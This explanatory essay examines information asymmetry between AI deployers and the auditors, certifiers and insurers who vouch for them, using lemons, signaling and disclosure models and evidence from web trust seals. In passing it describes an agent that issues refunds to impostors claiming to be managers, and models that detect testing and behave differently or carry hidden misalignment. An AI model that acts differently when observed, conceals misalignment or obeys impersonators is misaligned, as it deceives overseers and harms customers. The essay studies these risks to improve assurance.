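# Information asymmetry between AI deployers and those who certify their safety

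## What do AI deployers know that certifiers do not?

Information asymmetry exists when one party to a transaction knows facts that matter to the other party, who cannot easily check them. The seller of a used car, for example, knows how often it has broken down, which the buyer cannot tell by looking at it. A deployer, the firm that puts an AI system into use, is in the seller's position when it asks an outsider to vouch for the system's safety. The deployer may have trained the underlying model itself or built a product on another company's model. The outsider may be an auditor, a certification body or an insurer, and it usually works from whatever documents, accounts and staff the deployer makes available. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted over 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, though independent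 third parties made up a relatively small part of it.

Suppose a company sells an AI agent, a system that takes actions through software as well as writing text, to answer a shop's customer emails and issue refunds. A retailer considering it asks for proof that it is safe. *Third-Party AI Assurance Evidence* (2026), by the consultancy RockCyber, describes a familiar reply that consists of a policy document, a model card (a short description of the underlying model) and a sentence about taking safety seriously. All of that comes from the seller, and the retailer finds little independent evidence. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries. Only four of the agents had published safety evaluations of the agent itself. Developers had four weeks to correct the record, and four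 of the 30 sent substantive comments. So the seller hires an assessor, hoping for a certificate of the kind described in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, where an outside audit backs up the seller's answers.

### What stays inside the company

The company has tested its agent for a year. In some runs, the agent refunded people who merely claimed to be the shop's manager. The engineers rewrote its instructions and ran the test again, and the assessor receives only the run that passed. An agent that fails a test seven times in ten has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.7<sup>10</sup>) of passing at least once in ten independent tries, so a single pass is weak evidence to anyone who does not know the number of tries. The company also knows which tests it never ran, and which it ran and left out of the file.

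Near misses are just as hard for outsiders to see. Suppose an employee noticed forty duplicate refunds and reversed them before anyone complained. An assessor could ask the deployer about such incidents but would have no register to check the answer against. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* that aviation has mandatory incident reporting, while the United States has no standardized, mandatory channel for reporting AI failures.

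The test account may also run a different agent from the one customers use. The company may have switched the production agent to a newer model or added a tool, and next quarter it plans to let the agent change customers' bank details. An assessment applies only to the systems, risks and period within its scope. A certificate that covers refunds for the March version is not evidence that the agent handles bank details safely in July, even if the logo on the website looks the same.

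A deployer also knows which examples it used to tune its agent, so it knows whether they included the assessor's test questions. It probably does not know what data the underlying model was trained on. The model's maker holds that information, and Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents in their index rely on three model families, GPT, Claude and Gemini. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) concludes that an audit of a company building on such a model is fully credible only if someone has audited the model too.

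A similar gap exists between the laboratories that make these models and their assessors. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. The company was less confident in a fuller version that it kept private (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Its central estimate was just below two, and it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, read both versions and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

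METR's access is sometimes limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR using only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions. Anthropic has since started giving a METR team employee-like access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it does not publish everything because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. These reasons are fair, and they mean that outsiders cannot conclude that Anthropic is hiding a problem just because it withholds information.

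The facts that certifiers lack differ in how an outsider could learn them. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) separates "credence attributes", which show up only over many observations, from "Potemkin attributes", which outsiders cannot observe without inside information. Whether the refund agent treats some groups of customers worse than others is a credence attribute, and an assessor with enough test cases can measure it. Whether the company dropped an embarrassing test is a Potemkin attribute. More testing will not uncover it, so the assessor needs the company's records or an employee who will talk.

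### Hidden quality and hidden action

Some of the company's private knowledge is about how safe its agent is today. Economists call this hidden quality, and it leads to adverse selection, in which worse firms take up an offer more often than better ones. Suppose an insurer faces equal numbers of sellers of safe agents, each with expected claims of $10,000 a year, and sellers of unsafe agents, each with expected claims of $90,000. If it cannot tell them apart, it must charge about $50,000 to break even. The sellers of safe agents drop out because the premium is five times their expected claims. Only the sellers of unsafe agents remain, and $50,000 no longer covers their claims.

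Brundage and colleagues warn that responsible developers bear higher safety costs while less cautious ones make similar claims more cheaply. Papakonstantinou and colleagues compare the result to the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who cannot recognize quality discount every seller's claims alike. They cite a 2026 survey of 56 people who work in venture capital, in which 73% expected firms that handle AI more responsibly to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. Candour does not solve the problem, because a firm that documents its system's weaknesses reveals them to regulators, plaintiffs and competitors, while a rival that keeps quiet avoids this exposure.

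Other facts arise only after the assessor's visit. Once certified, the company might dismiss the two people who check large refunds, or stop reading its logs. This is hidden action, and it leads to moral hazard, in which a firm takes less care after being certified or insured because nobody observes its conduct. The firm need not have deceived anyone, since it may have been careful when it was assessed and later found that care was expensive and no longer earned it anything.

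Cihon and colleagues call hidden quality the "selection problem" and hidden action the "monitoring problem", and the two need different remedies. A single thorough examination can reveal hidden quality, but it does nothing about hidden action unless the assessor comes back, watches the system continuously, or leaves the firm with something to lose.

### Five ways of vouching for a system

An attestation is a signed statement that certain claims about a system or its controls are true. When the deployer alone signs it, it is a self-attestation. An audit is a systematic examination of evidence by a qualified party. It may include verification, which confirms a particular claim, and evaluation, which measures how a system or organization performs. Cihon and colleagues use "certification" to mean the attestation that a product, process, person or organization meets specified criteria. The assessor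 who examines the system and the certifier who issues the certificate can be the same body. A rating places firms on a scale instead of passing or failing them. Insurance is a promise to pay for specified losses.

| Form | Who examines | Who usually pays | Who relies on the result | Who bears the loss if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attestation | The deployer | The deployer | Buyers and regulators | Buyers and anyone harmed, unless law or contract shifts the loss to the deployer |
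| Audit | An outside assessor | The deployer | Boards, buyers, investors, regulators | Mainly those who relied on it; the auditor risks its reputation and sometimes a lawsuit |
| Certification | An assessor, for the certifier | The deployer | Buyers, who often see only the mark | Mainly buyers and anyone harmed; the certifier risks its reputation |
| Rating | A rating organization | The rated firm, or subscribers | Investors and buyers comparing firms | Mainly those who relied on it; the rater risks its reputation |
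| Insurance | The insurer, or an assessor it appoints | The deployer, through the premium | The insurer, in setting the price | The insurer, up to the policy's limit and outside its exclusions |

The insurer is the only one of these examiners that routinely loses money when its judgement is wrong. In the other forms of examination, the money mostly comes from the firm being examined. For instance, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it from the inside, although the company says pooled or government funding would be better.

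### The case for certification

In *AI Certification*, Cihon and colleagues argue that certification can remedy information asymmetry in AI. GCRI's summary describes the paper as probably the first research study of the subject. They reason that an accurate certificate gives buyers information held inside the firm without requiring them to repeat the examination. Buyers who care about safety can then reward safe firms, which gives other firms a reason to improve their conduct.

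This argument depends on certificates being accurate. If unsafe firms get certified, a certificate no longer shows that a firm is safe, a failure the paper calls symbol-substance decoupling. The paper recommends that assessors examine firms continuously and gather their own evidence instead of relying on the applicant's documents. Failing should have serious consequences for a firm, but the process should not be so burdensome that firms which would pass decide not to apply, since that would bring back adverse selection. Even an accurate certificate can fail to serve its purpose if its criteria are wrong, a problem called means-ends decoupling. For example, the refund company could meet every requirement for staff training and still sell a dangerous agent.

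The evidence comes from other industries. Studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, found that certified firms were more likely to have environmental practices in place, and that firms with those practices had improved environmental performance. These findings are encouraging, but they are correlations, and better-run firms may be more inclined to apply for certification.

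Later proposals accept this diagnosis but would have certifiers examine different things. Papakonstantinou and colleagues want certifiers to look at a system's results in use, including whether it benefits its users. Brundage and colleagues put more weight on deep access, meaning access to staff and to non-public material such as model internals and training records. Deep access addresses the refund company's missing tests more directly, because outcome data would reveal a suppressed test only after the failure had reached customers.

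### Why AI is harder to certify than most products

An AI product, unlike a kettle, can change after it is certified. Its maker may update the model, edit its instructions or connect it to new software, and its users may change what they ask of it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding may become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks". They propose that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when those conditions no longer hold. The refund agent's certificate, for example, would expire on the day the company replaced the model.

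Behaviour also depends on context. The same model may be harmless when it drafts emails for a clerk to approve and costly when it moves money unsupervised. Yet most evaluation targets the model and its outputs, as Papakonstantinou and colleagues complain, and leaves out who uses the system, for what purpose and under what oversight. Testing is also a context, and advanced models can increasingly detect it and behave differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concedes that this evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

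That admission points to the biggest difference from the used car, which is that AI deployers often do not know what they are selling. The usual account of information asymmetry assumes that the seller does. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its own assessment, that some forms of misalignment (behaviour at odds with what the developer intended) may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. A deployer in that position can sign a false attestation in good faith, and penalties for lying will not prevent such errors. The penalties may even make them more likely, because a firm that must disclose every risk it knows of has a reason not to look for others.

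The assessor knows more than the deployer about some kinds of failure. It may have tested rival systems or specialize in one type of attack, and it is under no pressure to meet a launch date. Brundage and colleagues report that government testers in Britain and the United States found safety problems before release, which the developers then fixed. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for the model Claude Opus 4.6, it received five passages missing from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions. It also used its own evidence, including measurements of several earlier Claude models and early results from tests it had not released.

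Deployers and certifiers can interpret much the same information differently. METR had access to the private report and extensive other non-public data when it wrote its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. More access would not obviously settle this disagreement, which is partly about how to measure whether a model has crossed the threshold.

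In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues that talk of verifying and auditing is premature for the risk that people lose control of AI systems. No settled methods exist for measuring that risk, and companies' claims about it are too imprecise for anyone to confirm or refute. This objection to certification has less force for the refund agent, because an assessor can at least count wrong payments. For loss-of-control risks, assessors would do better to investigate and to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can judge it. Confidentiality and limited staff time restrict how much they can do. After investigating an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, for example, METR published an appendix on its methods but kept back its prompts and code.

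## When does a certificate tell safe systems from unsafe ones?

The economic theory of certificates begins with Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), which describes a used-car market without them. Buyers cannot tell a bad car (a "lemon") from a good one, so they offer one price for all. Owners of good cars then leave the market, much as the sellers of safe agents gave up on the insurer's average premium.

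Akerlof gave an example in which this process destroys the market. Car quality ranges evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times that, so every car ought to be sold. But at a price p, only owners whose cars are worth p or less will sell. The average car on offer then has quality p/2, which a buyer values at 3p/4, less than the price. A higher price brings out better cars, but buyers still value the average car at less than the price, so no car sells at any price. Akerlof counted the trade that honest sellers lose in this way among the costs of dishonesty, along with what cheated buyers lose.

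Markets do not always unravel this far. Suppose a safe refund agent is worth $100,000 to a retailer and costs its maker $80,000 to supply, while an unsafe one is worth $40,000 and costs $20,000. A retailer who cannot tell them apart will pay up to their average value, so safe firms can cover their costs only if at least two-thirds of agents are safe. If 70% are safe, the retailer will pay up to $82,000, and safe firms can stay in the market on a thin margin. If 60% are safe, the retailer will pay at most $76,000. Safe firms then leave, and the price falls to $40,000 or less because retailers know that only unsafe agents remain.

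Akerlof listed several institutions that counteract buyers' uncertainty about quality. A guarantee moves the risk from the buyer to the seller, and a brand name gives a disappointed buyer a way to retaliate. Licences and diplomas certify quality directly, but he noted that the institution granting them must be credible.

### The cost of pretending

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out when a credential can be believed. In his model, an employer can see applicants' education but not their productivity. Less productive workers produce 1 and more productive workers produce 2. An amount of education y costs the first group y and the second group y/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else. Meeting the requirement then raises a worker's pay by 1. The less productive workers will not meet it if y* is more than 1, and the more productive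 workers will if y*/2 is less than 1, that is, if y* is less than 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly, even though education does not make anyone more productive in this model.

The same reasoning applies to a safety certificate. Let B be what a firm gains when buyers take it for safe, and let c<sub>safe</sub> and c<sub>unsafe</sub> be what the certificate costs each kind of firm. The certificate separates them when

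c<sub>safe</sub> < B < c<sub>unsafe</sub>.

If B is larger than both costs, every firm gets certified, and if it is smaller than both, none does. Either way, safe and unsafe firms make the same choice, so buyers can't use certification to tell them apart.

A certificate separates safe firms from unsafe ones by costing the unsafe ones more, so a certificate that is expensive for both can be useless. If both kinds of firm gain $1 million from a certificate with a $900,000 fee, both will pay it. Spence also found that raising a requirement within the range that already separates people uses up resources without improving the sorting. The cost must also depend on how safe the system is. A large company with a compliance department can produce safety policies cheaply however its agent handles refunds, while a small company with a safer agent may struggle to produce them. A certificate based on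 paperwork could then separate large firms from small ones while giving buyers little information about safety.

Suppose a certificate is worth $1 million in extra sales. The certifier's fee is $50,000, and honest compliance, such as testing the agent and employing people to check large refunds, costs another $100,000. A safe firm spends $150,000 and ends up $850,000 ahead. An unsafe firm can pay the fee, fill in the forms and skip the work, which puts it $950,000 ahead if nobody finds out. The certificate is cheaper for the firm that cheats, which is the reverse of what Spence's condition requires. Only the prospect of getting caught can correct this. If d is the probability of detection and P is the penalty, cheating stops paying when

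d × P > $950,000.

If the firm has a 5% chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed $19 million, while at a 50% chance $1.9 million is enough. The penalty is everything the firm loses if caught, including fines and cancelled contracts.

A small firm may not have $19 million to lose. If the whole company is worth $5 million, its owners can abandon it rather than pay a larger penalty, so the probability of detection has to reach 19% before cheating stops paying. A large penalty also can't make up for an assessor who accuses safe and unsafe firms about equally often. With a penalty of $19 million, a safe firm that faced a 4.5% chance of a false accusation would expect to lose $855,000, more than the $850,000 it stood to gain, so it would stay away too.

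Some unsafe firms would respond to the threat by complying honestly. If spending $100,000 on compliance made the agent safe, these firms would still make a large net gain, and the certificate would raise safety without separating safe firms from unsafe ones. The threat would not deter firms that do not know they are unsafe, so the assessor's own tests have to catch them.

Spence also described how a credential can persist without conveying any information. If employers assume the worst of applicants who lack it, everybody may acquire it, and nobody can safely drop out. A procurement rule could have the same effect. If a retailer refused to consider uncertified agents, every seller could have good reason to get the certificate, whether or not its agent was safe.

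### Who applies and who passes

Real certificates rarely separate firms perfectly, so a buyer needs to know how far one should shift the odds. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, derived the condition while studying the seals that websites display to reassure visitors. Write P(safe) for the share of all firms that are safe and P(cert | safe) for the share of safe firms that hold the certificate. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a certified firm is safe is

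P(safe | cert) = P(cert | safe) P(safe) / [P(cert | safe) P(safe) + P(cert | unsafe) P(unsafe)].

A certificate raises the probability that a firm is safe exactly when safe firms are more likely to hold one than unsafe firms. In symbols, P(safe | cert) > P(safe) exactly when P(cert | safe) > P(cert | unsafe).

To hold a certificate, a firm must both apply and pass. A good examination controls only the second step. Take 70 safe deployers and 30 unsafe ones, and an assessor who passes 90% of the safe firms and 60% of the unsafe firms that apply. The result depends heavily on who applies:

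| | Every firm applies | 40% of safe and 80% of unsafe firms apply |
|---|---|---|
| Safe firms certified, of 70 | 63 | 25.2 |
| Unsafe firms certified, of 30 | 18 | 14.4 |
| Share safe among certified firms | 77.8% | 63.6% |
| Share safe among uncertified firms | 36.8% | 74.2% |

When everyone applies, the certificate modestly raises a buyer's confidence that a firm is safe, from 70% to 77.8%. Lacking the certificate is much stronger evidence, since only 36.8% of uncertified firms are safe. In the second case the assessor is just as skilled, but safe firms hold the certificate 36% of the time (0.4 × 0.9) and unsafe firms 48% of the time (0.8 × 0.6), so a buyer would do better to pick a firm without it.

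Unsafe firms might well apply more often than safe ones. A safe firm with a long record and satisfied customers needs a certificate less than a firm with no reputation or a poor one. With these pass rates, a certificate is evidence of safety only if unsafe firms are less than one and a half times as likely to apply as safe ones. If they are twice as likely, the assessor must pass fewer than 45% of the unsafe applicants for a certificate to be evidence of safety. A buyer therefore needs some idea of which firms never applied, as well as how many applicants failed.

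Edelman offered two reasons why a worthless certificate may survive, even though buyers could learn to ignore it and firms could then stop paying for it. Some buyers are naive and go on trusting the certificate, and if there are enough of them, firms can profit from it indefinitely. Others learn slowly and judge the certificate by the firms that held it in the past. A certifier that starts with reputable members builds trust, which less reputable firms can then exploit. On this account, the average quality of certified firms should fall over time, so a certificate's early record may overstate the quality of the firms that hold it later.

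### When silence is not bad news

In some markets, if a seller can prove how good its product is but says nothing, buyers assume the truth is unfavourable. Grossman and Milgrom developed this argument, which economists call unraveling, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1979, published in 1981).

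Suppose four refund agents are worth $90,000, $70,000, $50,000 and $30,000 to a retailer, and each seller has a test report that proves its agent's value. If no seller publishes, the retailer offers each of them the average, $60,000. The sellers of the two best agents can get more by publishing, so they do. The retailer then offers $40,000, the average of the remaining two, for an agent without a published report, so the seller of the $50,000 agent publishes as well. Only the $30,000 agent is left, and the retailer can infer its value from the missing report. The retailer therefore learns every agent's value without a law that forces sellers to disclose it.

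If this worked for AI safety, certifiers would have little to do beyond confirming that reports were genuine. But it depends on strong assumptions, the first of which is that disclosure is free. Suppose preparing a publishable report costs $15,000. The two best sellers still gain by publishing, but the $50,000 seller would spend $15,000 to raise its price by $10,000. It therefore stays silent, and buyers can't tell it from the worst. The security and legal risks of publishing AI test results can also deter disclosure.

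The second assumption is that every seller has the evidence. The economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unraveling also stops when buyers are unsure whether a seller has evidence, as *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) explains. Suppose that half of all sellers have never tested their agents, and that values are otherwise spread as before. A retailer who meets a silent seller cannot tell whether it has no report or is hiding a bad one. The fair price for a silent seller's agent is about $53,000, because most silent sellers are untested and their agents are worth $60,000 on average. Sellers who know that their agents are worth $50,000 or $30,000 therefore gain by staying silent. The incentive to test also weakens, since an untested firm gets the same price as one hiding a bad report.

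This seems close to the situation with AI agents, where Staufer and colleagues found published safety evaluations for only four of 30. If buyers believed that the other 26 developers all had unpublished results, they would treat them as the worst on the market. Buyers cannot be sure of that, so silence harms those developers much less. Requiring firms to test, or to say publicly whether an assessor has examined them, would remove much of this uncertainty even if firms could keep the results private.

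Finally, buyers have to infer that a silent seller probably has bad news. If a naive retailer keeps offering $60,000 for silent sellers' agents, the two worst sellers have no reason to publish. Evidence from food labels suggests that many buyers are naive in this way. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) summarizes research in which makers of good products label them voluntarily, makers of bad ones often do not, and mandatory labels then change what people buy. Shoppers would have learned little from mandatory labels if they had already treated a missing label as bad news.

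### What a certifier gains by revealing little

So far the certifier has been a neutral examiner, but it usually has to earn money. In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) asked what a profit-maximizing monopoly certifier would reveal. In the markets he studied, it reveals only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and it can still capture a large share of the gains from trade. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) describes this policy as revealing almost no information.

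The four refund agents show how a certifier can profit from a certificate that gives the retailer no information. If the certifier sets a standard so low that all four pass, the retailer values a certified agent at the average, $60,000, and assumes that an uncertified one must be the worst, worth $30,000. Each seller will then pay up to $30,000 for the certificate, and the certifier collects nearly $120,000. It could not charge so much for reporting exact values, because the $50,000 seller would gain at most $20,000 and the $30,000 seller would gain nothing. The certificate is as useless to the retailer as Spence's prerequisite, but here the certifier profits from keeping it that way.

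The conclusion is weaker when certifiers compete, because Lizzeri also found that competition among them can lead to full disclosure. It is also weaker for AI deployers, who can decide how much to spend on safety, whereas the sellers in Lizzeri's model cannot change their quality. If all firms get the same certificate, none of them has a reason to spend more, so a certifier that wants better products to certify has to reveal some information about quality. In *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, Albano and Lizzeri (2001) found that a certifier improves sellers' incentives when they can choose their quality, although quality stays lower than it would be if buyers were fully informed.

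Asseyer and Weksler reach a different result by assuming that sellers do not know their own quality until the certifier examines them. As in the situation Dye described, buyers cannot see whether a silent seller skipped the examination or hid the result, but here the certifier's own pricing creates that uncertainty. A seller with a bad result can pass as unexamined, which makes the examination worth more. The certifier therefore prefers to sell a precise report at a high fee to only some of the sellers.

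Suppose that agents' values are spread evenly from $0 to $100,000, and that supplying an agent costs the seller 80% of its value. By Asseyer and Weksler's formulas, a certifier that reports exact values charges $18,000, and about 56% of sellers buy an examination. Those who learn that their agent is worth less than $40,000 don't disclose the result, so only a third of all agents reach the market with a certificate. A regulator who wanted buyers to know as much as possible would choose a coarser report, which gives the exact value of agents worth over $80,000 and a fail to the rest. If examinations cost the certifier less than $10,000 each, its best fee would fall to $10,000, and every seller would buy one. Sellers whose agents failed could then no longer pretend that they hadn't been examined, and buyers would know more about the market as a whole.

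Asseyer and Weksler cite figures that fit this account. Only about half of US municipal bonds have a credit rating, which uses a scale of around twenty steps, while the much coarser Energy Star label for efficient appliances covers 96% of the American dishwasher market. This is weak support, because bonds and dishwashers differ in many other ways.

A certifier may issue pass/fail marks for reasons other than concealing something for profit. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018) found in *Coarse Grades* that even a certifier who wants to inform the public as fully as possible may prefer coarse grades, because more firms will take part. The same mark could come from Lizzeri's profit-seeking monopolist or from a public-spirited regulator. To tell which, a buyer would have to know how many firms failed and how many never applied.

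Which model suits AI depends on what the deployer knows. In Lizzeri's model, sellers know their quality exactly, like a company that has watched its agent give refunds to impostors and left those runs out of the file. In Asseyer and Weksler's model, sellers are more like a laboratory that cannot tell whether its AI has hidden misalignment. Their result that only some sellers get certified still holds if sellers have a vague idea of their quality beforehand, but they did not extend it to sellers who know a lot. Most deployers probably know a lot about some risks and very little about others, and neither model covers that mixture.

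### How people choose among AI systems of unknown quality

All of these models assume that buyers reason well about probabilities. Erlei and colleagues tested this with 330 people recruited online. Each person made 30 decisions in three tasks: judging whether a skin image showed signs of cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. A good system was right 90% of the time and a lemon 15%. Participants earned 30 coins for a correct answer and found out after every decision whether it had been right.

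The researchers varied how many of the ten systems were lemons (three, six or nine) and what participants could see. Three groups of 50 saw only the systems' names. Another three groups of 50 also saw an accuracy score for each system, which was high for all the good systems and for a third of the lemons. A final group of 30 had nine lemons and also saw the quality of each system's training data, which identified the one good system with certainty.

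The accuracy score works like a certificate that every good system passes and one lemon in three also passes. How much it tells a buyer depends on how many lemons there are:

| Lemons among ten systems | Chance that a high-scoring system is good | Extra coins per ten decisions when people saw scores |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 87.5% | 36.4 |
| Six | 66.7% | 23.8 |
| Nine | 25% | 8.0 (not statistically significant) |

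The scores had no detectable effect on how often people used AI, but they helped people choose better when they did. With three lemons, the scores cut the odds of picking one by about 91%, and the gain of 36.4 coins equals roughly one more correct answer in ten. With six lemons, people who saw scores earned about as much as people who faced three lemons without scores. An imperfect label was therefore well worth having as long as good systems were reasonably common.

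With nine lemons, most high-scoring systems were lemons. Someone who picked a high-scoring system would be right about 34% of the time, while earlier studies suggest that people doing these tasks on their own are right 50% to 60% of the time. Participants should almost never have used the AI, yet the two groups without full information handed it about a third of their decisions. People who saw no scores overestimated the number of lemons when lemons were rare and underestimated it when they were common, and their estimates did not improve significantly with practice.

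People with full information made another mistake. Even when they could identify a system that was right 90% of the time, they used it for only 57.7% of their decisions, which cost them an average of 147 coins over the 30 rounds. They still earned far more than people who saw no scores. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI as possible reasons, but they did not design the experiment to test which of these was responsible.

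The experiment tests only the behaviour of buyers. Prices were fixed and the systems were simulated, so good sellers could not leave the market as they do in Akerlof's model, and no seller could game the scores. The lemons were also inaccurate rather than unsafe. Buyers soon notice a system that gets 85% of yes-or-no questions wrong, but an unsafe refund agent may handle thousands of customers correctly before it empties an account. A retailer would get much less feedback than the participants did, and even the participants learned little about how many lemons they faced.

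## Do security and trust certificates pick out the safer firms?

To test whether a certificate picks out the safer firms, researchers need a measure of safety that does not come from the certifier. Such measures are scarce, since buyers who could see which firms were safe would have little use for certificates. Edelman found one for the trust seals that websites displayed in the 2000s. The best-known seal came from TRUSTe, which charged each site up to $7,999 a year. A rival, BBBOnline, belonged to the Better Business Bureau, a network of American organizations that handle complaints about local businesses. In 1999 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, endorsed private seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy.

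### Web seals

Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company that ran automated checks on websites. One of its systems gave a different email address to every web form it found and counted the messages each address received. Another downloaded the programs sites offered, installed each one on a separate virtual computer and looked for spyware. Edelman compared SiteAdvisor's verdicts with the certifiers' membership lists for about half a million of the web's most visited sites.

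| | Sites in the sample | Untrustworthy sites | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnline privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnline privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The seal therefore failed Edelman's condition that safe firms must hold a certificate more often than unsafe ones, since only 0.17% of trustworthy sites held it, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy sites. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it slightly less on seeing the seal. Only fifty sites with the seal were untrustworthy, but even allowing for sampling error, the rate among TRUSTe's members was between about 4% and 7%.

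Sites that buy seals may differ from other sites in ways unrelated to honesty. Edelman controlled for a site's traffic and whether its address ended in .com or .org, and TRUSTe-certified sites still did worse. Sites with forms and downloads can also fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways than static pages can, and they may be more likely to want a seal. When he compared only sites with forms or downloads, the gap shrank by about a third but was still statistically significant, so complexity may explain part of the gap but probably not all of it.

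Old membership lists fit Edelman's prediction that the average quality of certified firms would fall over time. TRUSTe had 28 members in January 1998, none of them untrustworthy. By January 2006 it had 1,554, of which 3.4% were untrustworthy. (The 5.4% in the table covers only members among the most visited sites.) But Edelman had no record of how sites behaved in 1998, so he judged the early members by their conduct at the time of his study.

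His figures also cannot separate adverse selection from moral hazard, because they do not show whether the bad sites were already bad when they applied.

Vigorous enforcement would have helped with both problems, but TRUSTe relied mainly on users' complaints and on what sites said about themselves. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change its practices or privacy statement, and none led to an on-site audit or a revocation. A TRUSTe fact sheet reported only two revocations in ten years. With so little chance of detection, even a severe penalty would have deterred few sites.

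TRUSTe (2006) disputed an earlier version of the study. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful applicant had to change something first. It also said that it monitored members by planting email addresses, much as SiteAdvisor did, and that it had publicly expelled a company called Gratis Internet before New York's attorney general sued it. Edelman describes an earlier episode, in which TRUSTe investigated Gratis in 2004 after complaints and cleared it. The attorney general's case later revealed that Gratis had sold 7.2 million users' details, contrary to its privacy policy. Both accounts can be true, in which case TRUSTe acted late.

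The 12% rejection rate is a weaker defence of TRUSTe than it seems. If TRUSTe mostly rejected bad sites, its applicants were even worse on average than the sites it certified, and its screening was too lenient to correct for that.

TRUSTe also disputed the four certified sites that Edelman had named as examples. It said two had left the programme and a third had appeared on the membership list through a database error. The fourth was still a member. Removing all four would lower the share of untrustworthy sites in the certified group only from 5.4% to 5.0%. Carolyn Hodge, commenting for TRUSTe below the reply, said some companies were no longer in the programme because Edelman had pointed them out. Her comment supports his complaint that outsiders, not TRUSTe, were finding the violations.

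A better objection is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe measured different things. TRUSTe certified that a site disclosed its privacy practices and kept to them. Its rules did not limit how much email a site could send or stop it from bundling advertising software with its downloads. One certified site, MaxMoolah, had a privacy policy that allowed it to share email addresses, and a tester who gave it an address received 485 messages a week from many senders. Such a site could follow every TRUSTe rule. The study is therefore better evidence that visitors misread the seal than that TRUSTe broke its own rules. Edelman argues that visitors took seals as general signs of good business practice. He disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which is a reason to want a second measure, though the checks were automated.

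BBBOnline asked more of its applicants, who had to belong to a local bureau, have a satisfactory complaints record and meet about three dozen privacy rules. Its members did better in the raw comparison, but the evidence is weak. If they had been no better than average, about seven of the 287 would have been untrustworthy, and chance alone would produce three or fewer about 7% of the time. Edelman's regressions did not find a statistically significant advantage. He writes that the good result holds among complex sites, but his table prints that coefficient with a minus sign, which would mean the opposite. At most, the results show no clear sign that BBBOnline had the adverse selection found at TRUSTe.

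BBBOnline's careful review also limited how many privacy seals it issued. It had a backlog of applicants, had issued only 631 seals and later closed the programme to new applicants. The bureau's reliability seal had some 50,000 members, which received less scrutiny, and Edelman found them somewhat less trustworthy than the privacy seal's members.

### Industry programmes

American factories must report their toxic releases to the government, so researchers can also check environmental programmes against an outside measure. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used these reports to study Responsible Care, a code of environmental and safety practice. The chemical industry's American trade association adopted the code in the years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984. Members had to commit to the code, but the programme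 had no explicit sanctions for those that ignored it. King and Lenox found that firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to take part, and that members then improved more slowly than non-members.

The dirtier firms may have joined for reasons other than deception. Large, well-known chemical companies had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation, which could have led them to join regardless of their emissions. Their slower improvement is harder to excuse, because the programme promised improvement.

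Lenox and Nash (2003) compared Responsible Care with three other trade associations' programmes in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection*. They concluded that explicit sanctions, such as a credible threat of expulsion, help a programme avoid attracting the worse firms. This fits the theory that a certificate has to burden cheats more than it burdens honest firms. But four programmes in different industries are too few to separate the effect of sanctions from that of their other differences.

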